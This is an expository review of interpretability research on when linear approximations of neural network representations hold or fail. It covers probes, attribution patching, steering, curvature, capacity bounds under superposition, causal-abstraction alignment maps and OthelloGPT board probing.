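# When linear approximations of neural representations break down, and what second-order methods reveal

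## What it means to approximate a neural representation linearly

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the numbers it computes between input and output. A large language model computes millions of these numbers for every sentence, and no one can make sense of them one at a time. Most of the field's everyday tools therefore treat some relationship inside the network as linear, assuming that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers or that an effect grows in proportion to its cause. The network as a whole is not linear, so these assumptions are approximations. Although all of them are called linear, they fail in different places and for different reasons.

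### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector that the network computes at one layer for one token is called an activation. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

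Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens by computing weights over the current and earlier positions and copying in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons.

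Much of a transformer's computation is addition. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, and Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The nonlinear steps are the softmax inside attention, the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, the activation functions in the MLP layers, and the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it.

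### What each tool takes to be linear

A linear probe tests whether a concept is readable from an activation. A researcher collects activations from, say, French and English text and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot a + b$ is high for French and low for English. This assumes that a weighted sum is enough to distinguish the two. A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information, and *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, warns that probes often find features with no causal role. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that a linearly readable representation forms from the claim that later computation uses it.

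Attribution patching assumes that a model's output changes in proportion to changes in its activations. It approximates a slower experiment, activation patching, which Nanda illustrates with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store and John gives the bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how far the difference between the two names' logits moves back toward its clean value. Each activation tested requires another run. Attribution patching instead computes the slope of the logit difference with respect to all activations at once, then multiplies each slope by the change the patch would make to that activation. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold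 speedup for a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL. The method is accurate only if the slope at the starting point stays the same throughout the patch, so that half the patch would have half the effect. In Nanda's tests, this was roughly true for the outputs of single heads but badly wrong for the whole residual stream, where a patch replaces nearly everything at that position.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studies a common method called contrastive activation addition, which averages the activations over examples that show a behaviour, subtracts the average over examples that do not, and adds the difference to the residual stream. This is intended to change the target concept and little else. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis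 for Language Model Steering* (2026) separates two assumptions behind that intention. Linearity explains why adding a concept's direction changes the output at all. Avoiding side effects also requires that logically unrelated concepts lie along directions that do not interfere.

A network can satisfy one of these assumptions and violate another, and even where reading and steering both work, they may require different vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares two steering directions in OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. One comes from differentiating a probe. The other comes from differentiating through both the probe and the action head, the last part of the network, which turns the representation into movements. The first direction changes what the probe predicts for a given movement but doesn't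 account for how the action head will respond to the changed representation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for all of these tools is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. If features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are active with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and feature $i$ has direction $W_i$, the activation is

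$$a = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The strengths may be very complicated functions of the input; only the step from strengths to activation is linear. There can also be more features than dimensions. In what Elhage and colleagues call superposition, a network represents the extra features along nearly perpendicular directions, and the resulting interference is tolerable because few features are active at once. They expect linear representations because matrix multiplication and addition make up the vast majority of a network's computation, which makes information stored along directions the easiest for the next layer to use.

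*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis by how much of a network they cover. The weak form is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all or the vast majority that way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, but later wrote that it would have been justified to be more confident that the strong form is false. The distinction matters for one proposal for making models safe, which is to list all of a model's features and check each for danger, because the list is complete only if the strong form is true.

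The weak form has a different problem, which is that almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues observe that anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying it is not one of the "some". By their count, the phrase had appeared in five papers by the end of 2022 and in 612 by the end of 2025, often as an untested assumption used to justify a linear method. They propose that every such claim specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, since whether it holds depends on all four.

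Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, split the hypothesis another way, by what "linear" asserts about a concept:

- **Subspace.** The vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the one from "man" to "woman", and so on for every pair that differs only in gender.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe gives the probability that the concept takes a certain value.
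- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves others alone.

They then prove that, at the last layer, the subspace idea leads to the other two. If $\lambda$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the vector that the output matrix assigns to word $y$, the softmax makes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal to $\lambda \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$. If the differences for all such female-male word pairs are positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma$, then $\bar\gamma$ serves as the weights of a probe for gender. Steering requires a vector $\bar\lambda$ whose product with $\bar\gamma$ is positive and whose product with the corresponding vector for language is zero. Adding $\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda$ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

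The probe and the steering vector are different objects, even at the one layer where the theory is cleanest. Park and colleagues note that transforming the output vectors by any invertible matrix, and the activations by the compensating transformation, leaves the model's probabilities exactly the same. Suppose in two dimensions that both the probe weights and the steering vector are (1, 1). Stretching the first coordinate of the output vectors tenfold, and shrinking that of the activations to match, turns the probe into (10, 1) and the steering vector into (0.1, 1). The two are now about 79 degrees apart, though the model behaves identically. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalise this result, showing that we can identify a probe with a steering vector only after choosing a way to measure lengths and angles. Park and colleagues choose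 one that makes concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular, and under that choice the two vectors coincide.

The theorems apply only to the last layer, because it is the only one followed by just a matrix multiplication and a softmax. Most probing and steering happens in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that both work best there in experiments, but that the proofs do not cover those layers.

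### Gradient, Hessian and Taylor expansion

A score of the output, such as the logit difference in the John and Mary example, can be written as a function $M(a)$ of a single activation $a$, with the rest of the computation held fixed. The gradient $\nabla M$ contains the slope of $M$ with respect to each entry of $a$. If a patch or a steering vector changes the activation by $\delta$, the first-order estimate of the effect on $M$ is $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, which is what attribution patching computes.

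The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the slope along entry $i$ changes as entry $j$ moves. Entries on the diagonal measure bending along one coordinate, and entries off the diagonal measure how two coordinates interact. The second-order Taylor expansion puts the pieces together:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

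*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this expansion to split the error of attribution patching into the quadratic term and a remainder that, for smooth functions, shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$. The Hessian here measures the curvature of the whole network downstream of the patch, which is different from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. For an activation with 4,096 entries, the full Hessian would have nearly 17 million entries, but the quadratic term needs only the Hessian's product with $\delta$, which takes little compute.

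Adding a second-order term can improve a linear prediction, but a large error may remain. Suppose the score is a logistic function of a single number, and a patch moves that number from −4 to 0. The score rises from 0.02 to 0.50, a change of 0.48. The slope at −4 predicts a change of 0.07, and adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.21, still less than half the actual change. For a patch from 0 to 4, the actual change is again 0.48, but the slope predicts 1.00. The second-order term doesn't correct this error because the second derivative at 0 is exactly zero. A Taylor expansion is a local approximation around its starting point, so a zero Hessian there does not guarantee that the function is linear over the distance a real patch covers.

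### Two kinds of curvature

Suppose a concept has a continuous value $t$, such as a distance or a date. As $t$ varies and everything else stays fixed, the activation traces a path $a(t)$. Manifold curvature is the bending of that path, or of the surface formed by natural activations when several values vary, so it depends only on where those activations lie. Downstream curvature is the bending of the score $M$ as a function of the activation, which the Hessian measures. It depends on how the rest of the network processes an activation, and it is defined at every point in activation space, including points that no natural input produces.

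A manifold can be curved while the function applied to it is linear, and the reverse is also possible. The path $(t, \cos t, \sin t)$ is a helix and bends everywhere, yet its first entry is $t$, so a linear probe recovers the value perfectly, and any score that is a weighted sum of the entries has a Hessian of zero with respect to them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that when language models infer a distribution from a series of numbers, the distribution's mean can be readable locally even though the underlying representation bends substantially. In the opposite case, a concept's activations lie on a straight line and the next layer passes them through the logistic function. A linear probe works, but attribution patching is still off by the amounts computed above.

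The chain rule shows how the two combine. As the concept moves along its path, the second derivative of the score is

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2} M(a(t)) = \underbrace{a'(t)^{\top} H\, a'(t)}_{\text{downstream curvature}} + \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot a''(t)}_{\text{manifold curvature}}$$

where $a'$ is the direction of travel and $a''$ the bending of the path. The terms can even cancel. On a circle around the origin, with the squared length of the activation as the score, the first term is positive, the second is negative by the same amount, and the score stays constant all the way round. A plot in which activations form a ring is therefore no evidence that gradients mislead, and a large Hessian is no evidence of a ring.

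A further complication is that gradients include slopes in directions that lead off the manifold, where no natural inputs have shaped the network's behaviour. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) examines a readout built from the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of many outputs, and finds that the readout's usefulness depends substantially on this off-manifold part. The paper also reports a change to a LLaMA language model that removed the token "banana" from the readout without changing the model's outputs.

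### How a concept can fail to be one direction

Much of the evidence against the strong hypothesis consists of concepts that a single direction cannot represent. But such a concept is nonlinearly encoded only if neither one weighted sum nor a small fixed set of them can recover it across all the inputs of interest.

**An encoding can be linear and still need several dimensions.** The position of a robot's gripper has three coordinates, so a single direction can't represent it. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fitted linear readouts to MolmoBot, another robot-control model, and found that three dimensions were necessary and sufficient. They explained 92% of the variance in gripper position in houses not used for the fit, and straight paths through the room stayed nearly straight in the activations.

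One could also describe such a space as several separate one-dimensional features, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "irreducible" for features that cannot be split. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. The circles on which some language models place the days of the week are irreducible by this definition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later acknowledged that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Anthropic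 considers the second claim much deeper. Most methods would need little change if some features were not one-dimensional, but a failure of addition and scaling would reopen basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

**A representation may lie on a curve.** In MolmoBot, the representation of wrist angle traces an open arc. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes the representation of the character count in a line of text as a one-dimensional curve that ripples through a handful of dimensions, a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring values distinct. Such a curve can still pass the test, as the helix does, and even a flat circle passes in part. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a weighted sum and a threshold can pick out any run of consecutive days. They cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because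 a straight cut divides a circle into only two arcs. The encoding is therefore linear for some questions about the day and nonlinear for others. Engels and colleagues accept calling their circles linear, because a low-dimensional flat subspace contains them, or nonlinear, because that subspace has more than one dimension. This sense of "linear" is weaker than the one the test uses.

The direction that represents a quantity may change with the quantity's value. MolmoBot has one code for the distance to a target within 15 centimetres and another for longer distances. The two probe directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04. Erasing 32 directions belonging to the far code reduced the far probe's explained variance from 84% to near zero, while the near probe's stayed at 71%. Each probe's output levels off outside its own range, so without noise the sum of the two outputs would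 equal the full distance and the code would appear linear. In the real activations, however, a single probe for the full range did worse than the pair.

A linear approximation does worse when a feature's direction reverses with context. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the encoding was nonlinear. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A black piece is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a fixed direction for "black" would have to flip with the turn. Both sets of probes used the same activations, and only the researchers' choice of feature differed. Elhage and colleagues had already cautioned that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the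 features to be.

A feature found by a sparse autoencoder may exist in the model only as a combination of other features. Smith imagines a model with three directions for colours and three for shapes, and none specifically for blue triangles. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might instead learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape. "Blue triangle" is still linearly readable in the model, since the blue score plus the triangle score is highest when both are present. "Blue or triangular but not both" is not, because its sums fall between those for neither and those for both. Scenes with two objects raise a harder problem, of the kind studied in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). The sum of the feature vectors is the same for a red square beside a blue triangle as for a blue square beside a red triangle. A model that tells those scenes apart must store something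 besides that sum, and a catalogue of single directions for colours and shapes would miss it.

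## What theory says about linear and nonlinear encoding

If a network writes features into an activation as a sum of directions, later layers and researchers' probes have to recover the strength of individual features from that sum. Elhage and colleagues expected this to be easy. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (writing features linearly) from linear accessibility (reading them linearly), and prove that linear accessibility needs considerably more dimensions.

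### Written linearly but not readable linearly

A two-dimensional activation can encode three features along directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees if only one is active at a time, with a strength between −1 and 1. Every activation then lies on one of three lines through the origin. Anyone who knows the lines can tell which feature is active and how strongly, but a linear probe cannot recover this exactly. To read the first feature without error, the probe would have to return zero whenever either of the others is active, so its weights would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions. In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. The best weights are (2/3, 0), which return 2/3 when the first feature is at full strength and 1/3 or −1/3 when one of the others is at full strength.

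In general, if feature $j$ has strength $x_j$ and direction $W_j$, a probe for feature $i$ with weights $b_i$ returns

$$b_i \cdot a = x_i\,(b_i \cdot W_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(b_i \cdot W_j)$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference from other active features. To keep interference low, each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but those directions need not be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the features' directions are nearly parallel, all the probes are nearly parallel, and each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction, yet every reading is accurate. A high cosine between two features' directions is therefore weak evidence that the features interfere with each other. This construction requires long vectors, however. If all the vectors have length 1 and the permitted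 error is close to zero, each probe has to line up with its feature's direction, and different features' directions have to be almost perpendicular.

### How much room linear reading needs

Suppose there are $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions $d$ are needed to recover every strength to within an error $\varepsilon$, whichever features are active. If the decoder can be any algorithm, results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough for exact recovery. The decoder picks the set of strengths with the smallest total absolute strength among all those that would produce the activation, which is a nonlinear operation.

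If the decoder must be a set of linear probes, the smallest possible $d$ lies between two bounds:

$$\Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \;\le\; d \;\le\; O_\varepsilon\!\left(k^2 \log m\right)$$

Here $\Omega$ and $O$ hide constant factors that depend on $\varepsilon$. The lower bound holds for errors above $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, or about 0.07 for a million features with ten active. Both bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of features, so superposition remains possible on a huge scale. But they grow roughly with the square of the number of simultaneously active features, which is much faster than with a nonlinear decoder.

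The square comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. If any two directions overlap by at most $\mu$, then $k$ active features can shift a reading by up to $k\mu$, so $\mu$ must be no larger than $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions achieve this once $d$ reaches about $4 \ln m / \mu^2$, which is $4k^2 \ln m/\varepsilon^2$ when $\mu = \varepsilon/k$. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues use the fact that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. The matrix of all products $b_i \cdot W_j$ has rank at most $d$, so if $d$ is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A counting argument then shows that some probe has at least $2k$ interfering features. At least $k$ of these shift its reading the same way, and an input that activates only $k$ of them violates the guarantee.

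Most inputs are not that unlucky. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first, draws all the directions at random, and asks only that the chance of a failure be at most $\delta$. Interference terms with random signs mostly cancel, so their sum grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Without noise, the sufficient number of dimensions is

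$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The table uses the constants from the two proofs, with a million features and an error below 0.5, which is small enough to tell whether an on/off feature is on.

| Features active at once | Dimensions sufficient for every combination (Garg and colleagues) | Dimensions sufficient for a given combination with 99% probability (Vompa) |
|---|---|---|
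| 5 | 5,500 | 765 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 |

By the same formulas, an activation with 4,096 entries is large enough for four active features under the first guarantee and 26 under the second. The formulas give sizes that are sufficient but not necessarily the minimum, so a well-arranged set of directions might allow more active features.

Vompa checked the theory with 40,000 simulated trials per setting, using up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions. An estimate that treats interference as Gaussian came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. However, the simulations used random directions, unlike those in a trained network. For instance, "Christmas" and "December" may lie close together, which helps when they occur together but hurts when a text is about Christmas in July. Noise also takes up room, and the guarantee tolerates less noise as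 the number of features grows.

The limit remains when the probe's output passes through a neuron. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for on/off features when the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, even if the probe adds a constant and applies an increasing activation function. Vompa points out that the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, is a probe of this kind. It could therefore miss features that the model stores as ordinary directions. Vompa proposes an SAE that corrects its first estimate over several steps, which makes the decoding nonlinear.

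### Why a softmax favours linear structure

The capacity bounds assume linear encoding. The main theoretical argument that training would produce it starts from the output layer. There, the log-odds of one next word $y$ against another word $y'$ equal $\lambda \cdot (\gamma(y) - \gamma(y'))$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation and $\gamma$ gives each word's output vector. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the correct next word, which pushes these log-odds towards their values in real text.

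Now suppose that switching a concept, say from English to French, changes the log-odds between any two words by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the context. Let $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ be the final activations for two contexts that differ only in this concept. Then

$$(\lambda' - \lambda)\cdot(\gamma(y) - \gamma(y')) = \text{a constant for each pair } y, y'$$

whatever the context. If the differences between output vectors span the whole activation space, only one vector $\lambda' - \lambda$ can satisfy all these equations. The concept must add that same vector in every context, which is what it means for it to have a direction.

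Jiang and colleagues (2024), whom Lee and colleagues cite alongside the theorems of Park and colleagues, conclude that the softmax and the training loss promote linear structure in the representation used for prediction. Like those theorems, their proofs cover only the last layer. For a middle-layer activation $a$, the log-odds are $g(a) \cdot (\gamma(y) - \gamma(y'))$, where $g$ is the remaining layers. The argument then constrains $g(a)$ but leaves $a$ almost free, because a model could distort its middle-layer activations nonlinearly in any way that the later layers undo.

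The required regularity can also fail at the last layer. Lee and colleagues collect results in which LLaMA-2 7B has final-layer directions for gender, translation and plurals, but none for the relation between a part and its whole. Another result they include suggests that training data matters as well as architecture. Researchers found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose terms often appear together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues also discount one piece of supporting evidence, the finding that independent concepts are perpendicular under the inner product that Park and colleagues chose. Later work found that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too, because the space has so many dimensions.

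For a concept with several values, the softmax argument implies that each value adds its own fixed vector. The argument doesn't require these vectors to lie on a straight line, so the vectors for the seven days of the week could form a ring.

### Curves built from straight directions

A small example shows how a set of activations can be both linear and curved. Let a quantity $t$ run from 0 to 2, and give the model three perpendicular directions $W_0$, $W_1$ and $W_2$, one for each whole number. The strength of feature $i$ is $x_i(t) = \max(0,\, 1 - |t - i|)$, so it peaks when $t = i$ and fades to zero one unit away. The activation is

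$$a(t) = x_0(t)\,W_0 + x_1(t)\,W_1 + x_2(t)\,W_2$$

This meets the definition of a linear representation exactly. Yet as $t$ rises, the activation moves from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), turns 120 degrees there, and continues to (0, 0, 1). If the feature strengths vary more smoothly with $t$, the corner becomes a bend, and with more features the path becomes a long winding curve.

The bend exists because the three strengths are strongly correlated, since $t$ determines all of them. If they varied independently between 0 and 1, the activations would fill a cube instead of tracing a curve. The features combine linearly even though the combinations that occur lie on a curve.

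The two descriptions suggest different interventions. A probe with weights (0, 1, 2) recovers $t$ exactly everywhere on the path, so someone might try to raise $t$ from 0 to 1 by moving the activation halfway along the straight line from $W_0$ to $W_2$. The probe returns 1 at the resulting point, (½, 0, ½), but no input produces that activation. The natural activation for $t = 1$ is (0, 1, 0). If later layers process the three features separately, they will respond as if 0 and 2 were both half present. If they process $t$ as one quantity, their response could be anything. Geometry alone cannot distinguish these cases, but experiments can, for instance by splitting a change to an activation into a part along the curve and a part off it.

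Some disputes about nonlinear features are about what counts as linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model nonlinearly encoding a causal variable, meaning a quantity that the model's later computation uses. They count the circles that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week as multidimensional linear features. Lee and colleagues list the same circles as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, though the two groups do not disagree about any measurement.

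### Any network can match any algorithm

Researchers have to intervene on a variable to find out whether a model uses it, and causal abstraction is a framework for doing so. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be running. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, the algorithm might have a single intermediate variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. An alignment map translates the activation into new coordinates, some of which should hold that variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from a run on one input into a run on another, translates the result back to an ordinary activation, and lets the network finish. The trial succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap of its variable. The share of trials that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers find the map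 by training, and they usually restrict it to rotations of the activation space, which amounts to assuming that the network encodes the variable linearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

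- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The paper describes these assumptions as reasonable for language models. It proves that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding. It notes that the third can fail when the final activation has too few dimensions for the vocabulary.

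The proof in effect builds a lookup table into the map. The natural activations are countable and the real numbers are not, so the map can give each activation a unique value on every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input. Copying a coordinate from one run to another yields a mixture that no natural input produces. The map's inverse can send this mixture to any unused activation, so the proof uses one that makes the network output the desired answer. The right answers come from the map, and the network need not compute the intermediate variable.

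A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, using reversible neural networks as the nonlinear ones. In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the pairs agree, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or different in both. Rotations aligned well with the expected algorithm in early layers and much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps aligned almost perfectly in every layer, and reached over 80% accuracy even when the network had random weights. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

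They repeated the test on sentences with two names, using Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map aligned it almost perfectly at every step. Rotations came close only once training had finished. The results on untrained models go beyond the theorem, which covers only models that can solve the task.

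The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same result but have different intermediate steps. In their most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the first formula's intermediate values in its second layer, so they knew which algorithm it had learned. With rotations, accuracy was essentially perfect for that formula and about 75% for the other. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished. When they trained a network on the second formula instead, nonlinear maps matched both perfectly. A method that fits both algorithms equally well gives no evidence about which one the network learned.

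One reply is that the theorem is correct but sets the wrong standard. Geiger and colleagues compare it to older philosophical arguments that physical systems implement almost any computation if the definition is loose enough. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives real control over the output, but deny that this explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the map, and a lookup table is of little use for that.

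Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. In their main experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When they used separate sets of names, nonlinear maps no longer produced an alignment for the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained model, nonlinear maps still reached 100% and rotations did reasonably well. Testing generalisation therefore distinguished the genuine alignment from the spurious one, but only on one task and only after the researchers had worked out what to hold out.

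*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can produce false positives too, so going back to them would not rule these out. Suppose that one direction in a model separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can define a new coordinate that lies between the two. Copying this coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man turns "is" into "are", even though the model never uses gender to choose the number of a verb. The paper reports such a coordinate in Pythia-1B, found with a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions.

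The same kind of map seemed to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations alone had failed. Deleting the two dimensions it found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use them to add, but not proof, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that models can compensate for deleted parts. They also prove that rotations alone can produce the same illusion, though under stricter conditions.

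### What the proofs leave open

Theory can establish which inferences are valid, but whether its limits matter for a particular model depends on empirical facts, such as how many features are active at once and how later layers read them. Vompa notes that transformers can decode features iteratively and nonlinearly. A model that did so could pack features more densely than linear reading allows, and a linear probe would then miss some of them even though each had its own direction. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a network could gain by writing features nonlinearly and reading them linearly. They also observe that a layer can make only as many linear readings as it has neurons, far fewer than the number of features available to it, so a layer must do more than extract features one at a time.

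Theory also doesn't determine which alignment maps to allow. The choice depends on how the network encodes information, which is what the researcher wanted to learn. Deciding how powerful a probe should be raises a similar problem. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy tracked the language model's own progress during training much more closely with rotations than with nonlinear maps. They were inclined to take this as support for linear encoding but could not justify it formally. Researchers can check the assumption directly only in networks whose encoding they already know.

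## Experiments on small networks whose workings are known

The surest way to know how a network encodes something is to specify the encoding directly, as Tracr does by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. Networks that learn their own encodings are more informative, and if the task is simple enough, researchers can still check their findings against a known solution. Researchers first took the best-known case as evidence for nonlinear encoding, but later took it as evidence for linear encoding.

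### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and activations with 512 entries, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of the squares played so far, without the board or the rules, and it predicts a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% for a model whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games can't explain the result.

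Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, against about 27% on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons got the error down to 1.7%, but no lower than 25% on the random network, so its low error depended on what the trained network had learned. Li and colleagues also changed the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predictions switched to moves that were legal on that board. They concluded that the model had a representation of the board and used it, and that this representation had no simple linear form.

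Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found another explanation by looking at single neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. This would make sense if the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of recording its colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", which raised accuracy from at most 75% to over 99%.

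With colour labels, the probe faces an exclusive-or problem. Let $s$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when $s \cdot p = 1$. If the activation holds $s$ and $p$ along two separate directions, the four combinations are the corners of a square, with black discs at two opposite corners and white discs at the other two. No straight line separates them, but two ReLU neurons are enough, because

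$$\text{ReLU}(s+p) + \text{ReLU}(-s-p) - 1 = s \cdot p$$

at all four corners. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe had learned something of this kind. If so, the nonlinearity was in the probe and the model's own encoding was linear all along. Even the 75% has a mundane explanation. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

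Better labels alone would be weak evidence, since a researcher who tries enough labels may find some that happen to suit a linear probe, but here there is independent support. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also changed the model's internal board by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the residual stream. After they flipped a disc, the model's list of legal moves contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient-based edits and 2.72 with no edit. The edits had to cover several layers to work. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had correctly predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from a linear representation, while Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected the representation to be nonlinear.

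Later work has mostly strengthened the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracies, and a linear probe that succeeds even on a one-layer model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test for redundant copies of the board state. Removing the two directions that a linear probe uses for each square lowered a retrained probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. The retrained probe was also linear, so the test rules out a second linear copy but not a nonlinear one.

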